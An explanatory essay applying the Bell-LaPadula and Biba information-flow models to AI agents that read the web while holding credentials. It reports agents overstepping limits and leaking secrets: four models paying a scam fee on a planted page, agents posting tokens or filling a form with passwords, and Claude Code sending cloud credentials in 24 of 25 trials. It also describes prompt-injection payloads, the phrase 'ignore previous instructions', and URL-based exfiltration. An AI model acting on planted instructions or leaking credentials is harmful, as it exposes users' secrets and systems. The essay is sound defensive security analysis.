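# Combining Bell-LaPadula Confidentiality and Biba Integrity in AI Agents That Read the Web and Hold Secrets

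## The two models and the agent they are applied to

The Bell-LaPadula and Biba models are two sets of rules for what a running program may read and write. Researchers at the MITRE Corporation developed both in the 1970s for classified military computers. Bell-LaPadula protects confidentiality by keeping secrets from people who may not see them. Biba protects integrity by keeping unreliable data from influencing anything that must be reliable. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and ordinary code carries them out. An agent that reads the open web while holding passwords or access tokens needs both kinds of protection, because it reads text written by strangers, and strangers may want the secrets it holds.

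### Bell-LaPadula and the Trojan horse

Early time-sharing computers put people with different security clearances on one machine. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, some sites bought separate computers for their most highly classified work, despite the cost, to avoid the risk of a leak. An ordinary operating system could usually keep one user's programs away from another's, but it had no defence against a Trojan horse, a program that does the job its user wants and also does something the user would never choose.

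Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example. Tom lets Dick read a confidential file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal to Tom, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. Besides editing, it copies Tom's file into a new file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. This violates no permissions, because the editor runs with Dick's rights, Dick may read the file, and whoever creates a file may share it. Sandhu calls it hardly practical to require that every program on the machine be free of such hidden functions, so the remedy has to work even when the program is hostile and the user suspects nothing.

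Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid the mathematical groundwork for such a remedy. Its modern statement needs three terms. A *subject* is a running program that reads and writes. An *object* is anything that holds data, such as a file, a web page or a token. Each of them carries a *confidentiality label*, which for an object marks who may see the data and for a subject marks how secret the data it reads may be. The two rules are then:

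- **No read up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's label is at least as high as the object's.
- **No write down.** A subject may write to an object only if the object's label is at least as high as the subject's.

The older literature calls the first rule the simple-security property and the second the \*-property, or star-property. Both are mandatory, meaning no user can waive them by granting a permission.

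Suppose that Tom and Dick have Secret clearance and Harry has none. If Dick runs the editor at the Secret level, it can open Tom's file, but any copy it makes is Secret too, and Harry cannot read it. If Dick runs the editor at the Unclassified level, it cannot open the file in the first place. The editor is as malicious as before and gets Harry nothing. (Had Harry held a Secret clearance himself, the rules would not have helped, since they only govern movement between levels.)

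The second rule applies to programs, not people. A person with Secret clearance may write an unclassified letter because the organisation trusts them to keep secrets out of it, but they log in at the Unclassified level to type it. Practical systems also allow a few exempt subjects, which are programs that may break a flow rule because someone has vetted them.

The two rules allow an unclassified program to write to a Secret file, which can damage it. Some versions of the model prevent this by letting subjects write only at their own level. Biba's model is designed to prevent this kind of damage.

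### Biba's three policies

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs read it, and a few logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the routes, but almost no one should be able to change them, and a single label cannot express both requirements. Biba therefore gave subjects and objects a second label, for integrity.

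Biba wanted to prevent two kinds of sabotage. In the direct kind, which he compared to a knife attack, a hostile program overwrites the database. In the indirect kind, which he compared to poisoning someone's food, it leaves bad data or a bad subroutine for a trusted program to use, and the trusted program does the harm. To cover the indirect kind, Biba defined reading broadly, as any test of information that can lead the reader to one state or another. He counted running a program as reading it, because the computer takes its instructions from the program's text. He also counted requesting a service from another program as modifying that program, because the request changes what the program does next. Both definitions apply to AI agents, which act on text and make requests of tools.

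Biba's report contains three main policies. Under all of them, a subject may not write to an object more trusted than itself or call on a more trusted subject. They differ in what happens when a subject tries to read something less trusted than itself.

*Strict integrity* forbids a subject from reading less trusted objects or writing to more trusted ones. These strict Biba rules, no read down and no write up, mirror the rules of Bell-LaPadula. Under them, a subject that moves data from one object to another is no more trusted than the first object and no less trusted than the second. Trust therefore never rises along a chain of reads and writes, however long, so data from an untrusted web page cannot reach a trusted file.

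The *low-water mark* policy allows the read and lowers the subject's integrity label to that of the object. Biba proved the same guarantee for this policy but complained of its "rather disagreeable behavior". A program that reads one low-integrity source can lose the right to change files it needs to finish its work, and it cannot recover without a restart.

The *ring* policy allows the read and leaves the program's label unchanged. It still blocks direct sabotage, but the only protection it offers against indirect sabotage is the program's own checks on what it has read. Biba wanted someone to verify the program before relying on those checks.

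Each policy rests on an assumption about how a program behaves after bad input. Purdue University's course *CS590U Access Control* lists these assumptions. The ring policy assumes that the program can process any input correctly and still produce output of its stated quality. The low-water mark policy assumes that the program introduces no bad data of its own but that a bad source may contaminate it. Strict integrity also allows for contamination, and assumes that the program can produce data at only one fixed integrity level.

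According to the Purdue slides, confidentiality rules can treat a program as wholly hostile, but integrity rules always place some trust in it. This is because a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad output without having read bad data. A language model, for example, can write a wrong line of code from flawless sources. An agent's *integrity label* can therefore only mark whether an outsider could have shaped a piece of data, and data labelled "trusted" may still be wrong.

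### Labels, the join and the lattice

Dorothy Denning put the reasoning behind both models into a general form. In Sandhu's account of it, an information-flow policy has three parts: a set of labels, a relation that states from which label to which other label information can flow, and a *join*, which gives the label of data made from several sources. Denning asked four things of them:

1. The set of labels is finite.
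2. The flow relation is a partial order. Data can always stay at its own label; if it can flow from A to B and from B to C, it can flow from A to C; and two different labels never allow flow in both directions.
3. Some lowest label exists from which data can flow anywhere.
4. Every pair of labels has a join, and the join is the lowest label to which both can flow.

Labels that meet these conditions form a lattice. The military version combines levels from Unclassified to Top Secret with categories for separate projects, and can have a thousand possible labels. For an agent, two confidentiality values and two integrity values are enough to show the problem. The confidentiality values are *public* and *secret*. Data can flow from public to secret, and their join is secret. The integrity values are *trusted* and *untrusted*. Data can flow from trusted to untrusted, and their join is untrusted.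 A summary that draws on ten company documents and one anonymous forum post is therefore untrusted, however little the post contributed.

Biba drew his lattice with high integrity at the top, so that data flowed down it, while in Bell-LaPadula data flows up. Sandhu points out that top and bottom are conventions. Turn Biba's diagram over, and both models reduce to the same pair of tests:

- A subject may read an object if data can flow from the object's label to the subject's.
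- A subject may write to an object if data can flow from the subject's label to the object's.

Renaming the labels lets software that enforces one model enforce the other. The software can also enforce both together on paired labels, written here with integrity first. For example, an anonymous forum post that anyone may see is labeled (untrusted, public). The pairs also form a lattice, called the *product lattice*.

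A system can apply the tests with fixed or floating labels. With fixed labels, the subject is given a label before it starts and keeps it, and the system refuses any read or write that fails a test. Strict integrity works this way, as does Bell-LaPadula in its usual form. With a *floating label*, the subject's label is updated after each read to the join of the labels of everything it has read so far, and the system applies only the write test. Biba's low-water mark is a floating integrity label, an idea he took from an earlier "high-water mark" for secrecy.

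The choice between fixed and floating labels determines when a program runs into restrictions. A program with a fixed label is refused early and cleanly and can then try something else, but many objects are out of reach from the start, and somebody has to predict what the task will require. A program with a floating label starts with wide freedom and gradually loses it as it reads. The order of work therefore matters, since the program may edit a trusted file before opening an untrusted page but not afterwards. Over a long task, the label drifts towards (untrusted, secret), where almost no action is allowed. This drift is usually called *label creep*.

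### The agent loop

A current AI agent runs in a loop. The code around the language model assembles a text, the *context*, from the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. A call might fetch a web address or write lines to a file. The code runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before proposing the next call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a call. The *planner* is the part that chooses the next call, usually the model together with the code around it.

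In the terms of these 1970s models, the agent is a subject, and every tool result that enters its context is a read. Each later call can depend on anything in the context. A language model is an extreme case of a program whose inner workings nobody knows. For such programs, Sandhu advises assuming that information flows from what is read to what is written wherever it could.

The agent also has a weakness that Dick's text editor did not. A conventional program keeps its code separate from the file it is working on, so opening the file does not turn a sentence in it into a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one run of natural language. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the vulnerability to applications putting instructions and third-party data into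 a single context with no reliable way to keep them separate. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes the same problem in both cloud models and models that run on a user's own device, so moving the model from one to the other does not help.

This makes possible an attack called *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping the agent will act on them. It works like a Trojan horse, but the victim doesn't have to install anything. Harry had to write a working editor and get Dick to use it, while an attacker now only has to publish a paragraph. Developers can make the attack less likely to succeed, but Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once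 and for all. If he is right, the ring policy's assumption is the wrong one to make about a language model. Nobody can currently verify that a model will process every input correctly, so designers have to fall back on rules that assume contamination.

### Planted instructions on the live web

Some web pages already contain planted instructions, though few do. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles. Among 1.2 billion addresses they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Many of these were harmless; the most common wording tells the reader's AI to return some random numbers. But a search for known phrases also misses attacks that are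 worded differently, so the count could overstate or understate the danger.

Site operators had placed most of the injections on their own sites, but 220 came from users, in places such as comments and forum posts across 81 hosts, so an honest publisher can serve a hostile page. In the wider study, which added injections found through two other search services, about 70 per cent were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, where a person looking at the page would not see them.

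Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that detections in its malicious category had risen by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute figure, and the rise may be from a small base. Its researchers mostly found pranks and attempts to influence AI summaries or keep AI systems away. A few pages contained unsophisticated attempts to extract data or make the agent delete the user's files.

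The security company Forcepoint published ten examples in the same week. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes one page with a hidden request for the reader's API key (a password that one program uses with another), another with a command to delete a directory, and a third with step-by-step directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Sewani takes all ten as evidence of active attack, but some look milder. The page with the API key request also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a Help Net Security news article on the two reports.

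Whether models follow such text depends a good deal on the set-up. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real injections. The highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse.

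Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closer to a working agent. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, had found a site posing as documentation for a Python package. Hidden text on the site told AI agents that buying a three-dollar licence key would fix an error. Zscaler built a test agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with each of 26 models. Four made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site asked human visitors for the same fee, so this was partly an ordinary scam. In a second test, on a site that imitated a cryptocurrency service, two of the 26 models judged the fake genuine under some conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the real site.

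Twenty-two of 26 models resisted the first page, but an agent may read thousands of pages, and an attacker can rewrite a page until it works. Both access-control models were built to limit what hostile input can do once some of it eventually gets through.

### The running example

A company asks an agent to repair a failing software build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The build seems to fail because of how the code uses a public library, so the agent must read the library's documentation page. The agent holds a deployment token, which works as a password for releasing software. It can also change the company's private production repository, which holds the code that customers run.

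For a read, the label belongs to whatever the agent reads, and for a write, it belongs to the destination, which is anywhere a tool call sends data or takes effect.

| Operation | Kind | Label of the object or destination |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation page | read | (untrusted, public) |
| Read the deployment token | read | (trusted, secret) |
| Send a web request | write | (untrusted, public) |
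| Change the production repository | write | (trusted, secret) |

The documentation page is untrusted even if its publisher is careful and honest, because people outside the company could have influenced its content. The token is trusted because the company issued it, and secret because anyone who has it can use it.

A web request is a write as well as a read. Its purpose is usually to fetch something, but the server receives the address and everything attached to it, so an agent that puts the token in the address gives the server the token. The request is also a write under Biba's definitions, which count a request for a service as a modification of whoever receives it. Fetching the documentation page requires a web request, so the first row of the table cannot happen without the third.

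The repository is secret because only the company's staff may read it. For integrity, the Purdue slides distinguish labels that record the quality of an object's contents, which can change, from labels that record how important the object is, which do not. The page's integrity label is of the first kind and reflects where the text came from. The repository's is of the second kind because customers depend on the code, and the repository remains a trusted destination even after somebody has put a bad line into it.

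## Which reads and writes the combined rules leave open

A designer who wants both confidentiality and integrity must first decide whether each item in the system carries one label or two. Two labels let the agent do more than the very little that one label allows, but still not enough to finish the repair.

### One shared label

Suppose every subject and object has a single label, high or low, and the system applies both sets of rules to that label. The token and the repository are high. The documentation page and the outside servers that receive web requests are low. Bell-LaPadula lets the agent read only at or below its own level, and strict Biba lets it read only at or above that level, so it can read only at its own level. The limits are reversed for writing, so the agent can also write only at its own level. Sandhu calls the result a trivial policy because no information passes from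 one level to another.

A high agent could read the token and change the repository but could never open the page. A low agent could read the page and send requests but could not access the token or the code. The company would be dividing its tasks as military sites did when they bought a separate computer for their most secret work, except that both halves would be on one machine.

Isolated levels also fail two of Denning's conditions for a lattice. They have no join, so the system has no label for a file that uses data from both levels. They also have no lowest label from which data can flow everywhere. Sandhu gives the operating system's version number as an example of data that needs such a label, because programs at every level may have to read it.

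A single "high" or "low" label for both secrecy and trust is also too crude for some of the data a company holds. Its published release notes are trusted but public, while a customer's confidential bug report is untrusted but secret.

### Two separate labels

The *composite model*, as Sandhu calls it, keeps confidentiality and integrity labels separate, applying Bell-LaPadula to the first and Biba to the second. Data can then move only to places that are at least as secret as its source and no more trusted. In 1993, Sandhu described the model as popular and reported that several operating systems, databases and network products built for the military used it.

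With two values for each label, the product lattice has four positions:

- Data labelled (trusted, public) can flow anywhere.
- Data labelled (untrusted, public) can flow only to its own label and to (untrusted, secret).
- Data labelled (trusted, secret) can also flow only to its own label and to (untrusted, secret).
- Data labelled (untrusted, secret) can flow only to its own label.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the same four-label lattice for AI agents.

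The two models are logically compatible because both only prohibit actions. A subject can always obey both, if necessary by doing nothing.

In the running example, the page and the outside servers are (untrusted, public), and the token and the repository are (trusted, secret). The difficulty is that data can't flow between those two labels in either direction. The table below covers an agent with each of the four possible labels, fixed for the whole task, and shows which model causes each refusal.

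| Agent's label | Read the page | Read the token | Send a web request | Change the repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (trusted, public) | no (Biba) | no (Bell-LaPadula) | yes | yes |
| (untrusted, public) | yes | no (Bell-LaPadula) | yes | no (Biba) |
| (trusted, secret) | no (Biba) | yes | no (Bell-LaPadula) | yes |
| (untrusted, secret) | yes | yes | no (Bell-LaPadula) | no (Biba) |

Every label permits exactly two of the four operations. The agent can either read the page or change the repository, depending on its integrity label, and either read the token or send a request, depending on its confidentiality label.

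Two of the permissions are also less useful than they seem. In the first row, a public agent may add lines to the secret code in the repository but may not read it, because write access in Sandhu's version of Bell-LaPadula does not include read access. An engineer repairing a build would read the code first. An agent that does the same has read (trusted, secret) data, just as if it had read the token, so it needs the label in the third or fourth row. In the last row, the agent may read the page but cannot request it.

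### Why fetching a page is also a write

Websites commonly log the full address of each request they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this by planting text that gets the model to load an address on the attacker's server with private data attached to the end. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. The user may not notice, because loading an embedded image or previewing a link also sends a request.

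The address may not show where the request will end up. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a link to a well-known domain can lead to a server that the attacker controls. A designer who labels a destination by the first domain name in the link can therefore mislabel it.

Bell-LaPadula forbids an agent that holds secrets from sending any outside request, including one for a page that thousands of developers open every day. Even a request for a harmless page can leak information. By choosing between two pages on one server, the agent can reveal one bit of a secret token to the server's owner, and a long enough series of choices can reveal the rest.

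A fetch is therefore a write followed by a read, and the combined rules let only an agent labelled (untrusted, public) do both. Under Bell-LaPadula alone, a public agent could fetch the page and then change the repository. Under Biba alone, an untrusted agent could fetch the page and also read the token. Under both models, an agent that fetches pages can neither change the repository nor read the token, although its task requires both.

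Some tools read and then write in a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. Before the call the agent has read nothing secret, so a system that checks the agent's current label allows the email and registers the secret only afterwards. The system has to check the label the agent will have after the tool reads the ledger. A designer needs to break every tool down into its reads and writes, in the order they happen, before applying the rules to it.

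### The two forbidden pairs

The results in the table follow from one condition. Suppose that an agent reads *x* and writes *y*. With an arrow for "data can flow to", the two tests require

label(*x*) → label(agent) → label(*y*).

Because flow is transitive, label(*x*) → label(*y*) must also hold. Conversely, if data can flow from *x*'s label to *y*'s, an agent that carries *x*'s label may read *x* and write *y*.

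A task with several reads and writes needs an agent label to which every read can flow and from which data can flow to every write. The lowest label that could work is the join of everything read. Data can flow from a join to a destination exactly when it can flow there from each of the labels that went into it. A designer can therefore check a task one pair at a time, without trying out labels for the agent:

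| | To a web request | To the repository |
|---|---|---|
| **From the page** | allowed | forbidden by Biba |
| **From the token** | forbidden by Bell-LaPadula | allowed |

Each forbidden pair would allow an attack. If the page can influence the repository, a planted instruction can lead the agent to put a back door into code that customers run. If the token can end up in a web request, a stranger can obtain the company's password for releasing software.

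The allowed pairs also carry some risk. A hostile page may influence the agent's next web request, so it can send the agent to other pages the attacker chooses. Costa and colleagues point out that a confidentiality check limits what a prompt injection can achieve but does not by itself prevent one. An attacker who takes over an (untrusted, public) agent cannot steal secrets or damage trusted files, but can still run up the company's bill by making the agent work longer.

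This holds only if the requests have no serious effect at the other end. In Zscaler's test, four models followed a web page's instructions to pay a fee, and a payment is also a web request. The designer should label a payment service as a trusted destination, like the repository, so that Biba's rule stops an untrusted agent from using it.

The other allowed pair would let the agent write the token into the source code, since both are secret. Every employee who can read the repository could then read the token. A more detailed confidentiality label, which Costa and colleagues also describe, can prevent this by listing who may see each piece of data. The two forbidden pairs would still be forbidden, because the owner of the documentation server would not be on the token's list and outsiders could still influence what the page says.

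### How the order of work changes the result

The four-row table assumes a fixed label. If the label floats, which reads and writes are allowed depends on the order in which the agent does them. Costa and colleagues treat the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public by default, so an agent normally starts at (trusted, public). *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, by Stefan, Russo and colleagues, describes a programming library that uses floating labels. *SPA* (2026) describes how a system checks such a label at each tool call an AI agent makes.

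Here is the running example in two orders.

| Step | Token first | Page first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| 1 | The agent reads the token and becomes (trusted, secret). | The agent fetches the page and becomes (untrusted, public). |
| 2 | It tries to fetch the page. Bell-LaPadula forbids the request. | It reads the token and becomes (untrusted, secret). |
| 3 | It may still change the repository. | It tries to change the repository. Biba forbids the change. |

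If the agent reads the token first, it never sees the documentation. It can still edit the code, but it has to guess at the repair or rely on the model's existing knowledge of the library. If it fetches the page first, it can still read everything else, because a floating label permits every read. Biba's rule bars it from changing the repository as soon as the page enters its context, but the refusal comes only when it tries to save its work. By then it can no longer send web requests either.

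Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the same set of reads produces the same final label in any order. The order still determines which writes come early enough to be allowed. It can also determine what the agent can read, because fetching a page begins with a write.

If the fetch counts as one step, the example has three steps, which the agent could take in six orders. Biba requires the agent to change the repository before it fetches the page, and Bell-LaPadula requires it to fetch the page before it reads the token. The only order that satisfies both is to change the repository, fetch the page, and then read the token. The agent would have to repair the code before reading the documentation and without having looked at the code. A floating label therefore permits all the operations, but only in an order that makes the documentation useless.

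### Label creep

The page-first run is an example of label creep. In the four-label lattice, each half of the label can change only once, so two reads can take an agent from the least restricted label to the most restricted.

An agent cannot undo the change to its label by deleting what it has read. Suppose a web page recommends switching off a test, the agent adopts the idea, and the code around the model then removes the page from the context. The plan to switch off the test remains, and it came from the page. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the same problem for secrets in ordinary programs. A program may set a public variable only when a secret has a certain value. If the variable stays unset, there is no write for the system to check, yet anyone who can see the variable learns something about the secret. The label therefore has to stay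 high after the program has finished with the secret, and lowering it could leak information.

Reading something more reliable does not help either. If the agent then reads the company's own coding guide, the join of trusted and untrusted data is still untrusted. Kravchenko and colleagues prove more generally that when the agent's label is too restrictive for a write, no further reads can make the write acceptable. Restarting the agent with an empty context restores its label, but the agent loses everything it learned from the page.

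The labels on stored data can also rise over time. In one early form of the high-water mark, opening a file while working on a more secret one raised the label of the less secret file. If someone looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary while writing a confidential document, the dictionary became confidential. If the next person used it for a secret report, it became secret. The label on a notes file that an agent keeps between tasks could rise in the same way if the system raises it whenever the agent adds something more restricted.

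Sabelfeld and Myers judged that label creep makes systems of this kind "too restrictive to be generally useful". More than twenty years later, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, whose label "can quickly become too restrictive" as data passes through the model.

An agent at (untrusted, secret) may still write to places with the same label, such as a draft that only the company's engineers can see. Whether it may answer the user depends on how the designer labels the answer. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as having no consequences and check only the tool calls. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a program fetches data from the web and the system rejects its attempt to write that data to the user. Under Costa and colleagues' more lenient approach, the agent can still propose a repair, and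 an engineer can decide whether to apply it.

### Three ways out

The conflict is between security and usefulness. Each refusal in the example blocks a flow that could do serious harm, but the refusals together also block the repair. One agent cannot perform all four operations in a useful order while the system enforces every rule. The designer has to give up one part of that arrangement, which leaves three possibilities:

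- split the subject, so that different programs perform different operations;
- withhold an operation, so that the agent never reads the token, for example;
- permit an exception, which means declassification if it lowers a confidentiality label and endorsement if it raises an integrity label.

Designers of conventional systems met the same limits. Karger, Austel and Toll (2000) report in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* that working implementations of both models needed exempt subjects. They also criticise Biba's model for not accommodating a program built to a high standard so that it can read and judge unreliable data. Sandhu describes a design by Steven Lipner for commercial data processing that combined the two models and offered 192 labels. Lipner used only nine of them, and he still had to let one group of system programs write down.

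Of the two forbidden pairs, the one Bell-LaPadula forbids is easier to avoid. The repair doesn't require sending the token to the documentation server. Bell-LaPadula blocks the fetch only because an agent that has read the token might send it, so a program that has read neither the token nor the private code can fetch the page. The pair that Biba forbids is harder to avoid because the company wants the documentation to influence the code. Splitting the agent into a reader and a writer is not enough, since Biba's guarantee holds along any chain of programs. The reader's notes are as untrusted as the page, and a trusted writer may not read them. A split can reduce how much passes between the two programs, but the design still needs an exception to Biba's rules if the page is to affect the repair at all.

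## Removing a capability or keeping the credential out of the model's reach

The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to take one of the four operations away from the agent. If the task needs all four, an ordinary program can often hold the secret and use it on the agent's behalf, so the model never reads it. Neither remedy requires the system to label data, so a designer should try both before a more complex design.

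### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent three capabilities at once:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

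An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that let an agent read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private repositories, and expose what it found there by proposing code changes.

Willison's advice is mainly for people who assemble agents from other people's tools. When researchers report a leak of this kind in a commercial product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which the data got out. No vendor can do that for a combination the user has put together. Willison says nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability, and he dismisses filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks because that is a failing grade in web security. He thinks the only safe course for these users is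 to avoid the combination.

In the running example, the page, the token and the web request supply the three capabilities. The trifecta doesn't include the change to the repository because it covers only theft. An agent that could read the page and write to the repository, but had no private data, would pass Willison's test and could still put a back door into the code. His rule covers the flow that Bell-LaPadula forbids but not the one that Biba forbids.

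It is also more lenient than Bell-LaPadula, because an agent that has read the token may still send outside requests as long as no attacker can get text to the model. That is reasonable if secrets leak only when somebody tries to steal them.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy of the Chromium browser project. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

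- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts when the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

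Properties B and C are broader than Willison's versions, which matters for the repository.

| Operation | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation page | untrusted content | A |
| Read the deployment token | private data | B |
| Send a web request | external communication | C |
| Change the production repository | not covered | B and C |

The repository is a sensitive system, and editing it changes its state. An agent that reads the page and edits the code therefore has all three properties even if it never accesses the token, so Meta's rule also covers the combination that Biba forbids.

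The company can choose among three unsupervised designs, which Meta names after the properties the agent keeps:

- An **AC** agent reads the page and sends requests but cannot reach the token or the repository. This matches the label (untrusted, public). Meta's example is a research assistant that browses in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with no saved logins.
- An **AB** agent reads the page, the token and the private code but changes nothing and sends nothing out freely. This is close to (untrusted, secret). Meta's example is a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm each booking and opens only addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones it has composed. It cannot attach a secret to an address, though it could still leak a little through its choice of pages.
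- A **BC** agent reads the token, changes the repository and sends requests, but reads nothing an outsider could have written. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that filters its inputs by author. No single label allows this combination, because Bell-LaPadula would refuse the requests.

### Where these rules are coarser than labels

Both rules apply to a whole session, whereas labels apply to a particular flow of data, so the rules sometimes forbid harmless work. Suppose a support agent reads a customer's email, looks up the customer's order and replies to the same customer. The agent has all three of Meta's properties, so it needs supervision. A label that lists who may see the order would allow the reply, because the customer is on the list.

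The rules can also permit harmful work. For example, an agent might read the web and edit the company's published release notes. The notes contain nothing private, so a designer could decide that they are not a sensitive system and that the agent has only properties A and C. But customers rely on the notes, so a designer applying Biba would label them trusted, and the system would block the edit.

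A fresh session is another weak point because it clears the context but not the agent's files. Anthropic's review of its own security failures, *How we contain Claude across products*, warns about planted instructions that end up in an agent's stored memory or working folder. The agent reloads them each time it starts. By Meta's definition, the next session could have properties B and C and no obvious untrusted input. An integrity label on the stored file would still mark it as untrusted.

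Meta allows an agent to change configuration within a session. An agent could start as AC to use the internet, then gain access to internal systems after the code around it permanently disables communication. This resembles the page-first order under a floating label, except that disabling communication protects the secrets but does not by itself stop the agent from editing the repository under the page's influence. To prevent that, the code must also disable changes to trusted systems.

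Meta says its rule does not address some problems, such as an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation in its answers. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks where nobody is available to approve anything. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, suggests that prohibiting the full combination may suit higher-risk uses, but warns that this may make agents less useful.

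For the build agent, the token is the easiest thing to remove, because the agent needs it only to release the repaired code. If the company's release system deploys each change after an engineer accepts it, the agent needs no token.

### Why the model should not hold the token

An agent can leak a credential even when nobody attacks it. The identity-management company Okta tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many models. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, report that one agent, asked to fill in an enquiry form on a mock shop's website, entered its entire store of passwords and keys in the email address field without being told to reveal them. The agent ran on a small model built without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how often a leading model would do this. But the leak broke Bell-LaPadula's no-write-down rule, and it shows why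 that rule makes no exception for a program that no attacker has reached.

Okta's other tests used stronger models. In one, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the chat account through which a user controlled the agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the user's computer. At first it avoided posting an access token in the chat, but the researchers eventually got it to do so indirectly. Posting the token also broke the no-write-down rule. Biba's rules would not have helped if the designer had labelled the user's chat messages as trusted, because the attacker's commands would have carried the same label.

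Anthropic saw a similar problem in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The company concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented the leak, because the instruction came from the user and looked legitimate. A confidentiality rule that does not depend on the model's judgement can still work when an integrity label is wrong.

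### How a credential broker works

If the agent has to release the software itself, the company can put a *credential broker* between it and the deployment service. The broker is a separate program that keeps the token and adds it to the agent's requests. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The developer stores the token with the broker and names the one service it is for. The model receives only a handle, a name that stands for the token.
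2. The model writes a request to the service, with the handle where the token would go.
3. The broker checks the destination. If it is the named service, the broker replaces the handle with the token and forwards the request. Otherwise it never adds the token.
4. The broker passes the reply back to the agent.

OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for a tool that lets models run commands, describes a setup in which the model receives a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and a helper process inserts the real credential only for approved destinations. dvergr, a small open-source project, also removes the credential from responses, because some services repeat part of a request in their reply, which would expose the credential to the model.

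Encryption complicates the third step because a program that only relays encrypted traffic cannot read a request or add a token to it. Anthropic's guide to deploying its agents securely offers two solutions. The agent can call a tool that makes the whole authenticated request from outside the sandbox. Alternatively, the broker can decrypt the request, add the token and encrypt it again, which works with any web service but requires the agent's environment to accept the broker's security certificate.

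A broker can check more than the destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for the online version of Claude Code that closely fits the running example. When the agent sends code to a repository, it identifies itself to the broker with a limited credential made for that purpose. The broker verifies the credential and inspects the request, for example checking that the code is going only to the user's configured branch (a separate line of changes within a repository). It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

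The limited credential is still readable inside the sandbox, so it should be as useless as possible if stolen. In Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, the user's own credentials stay in the computer's protected store. The agent's environment receives a token with reduced rights for that session, which the user can revoke separately. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that stays in the environment but can only connect that environment to OpenAI's service. OpenAI also warns that a secrets manager does not protect a token if the system then copies it into the environment, because any code the agent writes can read it there.

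Other copies of the token cause the same problem. Developers often leave passwords in configuration files, and Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose them. Before relying on a broker, the company has to remove such files from everywhere the agent can read.

The token never raises the agent's label to secret, because the agent reads only the handle. A designer can label the handle public as long as it is useless to anyone outside the sandbox. The broker reads the token and sends it over the network. With only two confidentiality values, that counts as a write down, and it is the only one the design permits. The broker is therefore an exempt subject, but a person can realistically vet it because it can be a short program with fixed behaviour and no language model.

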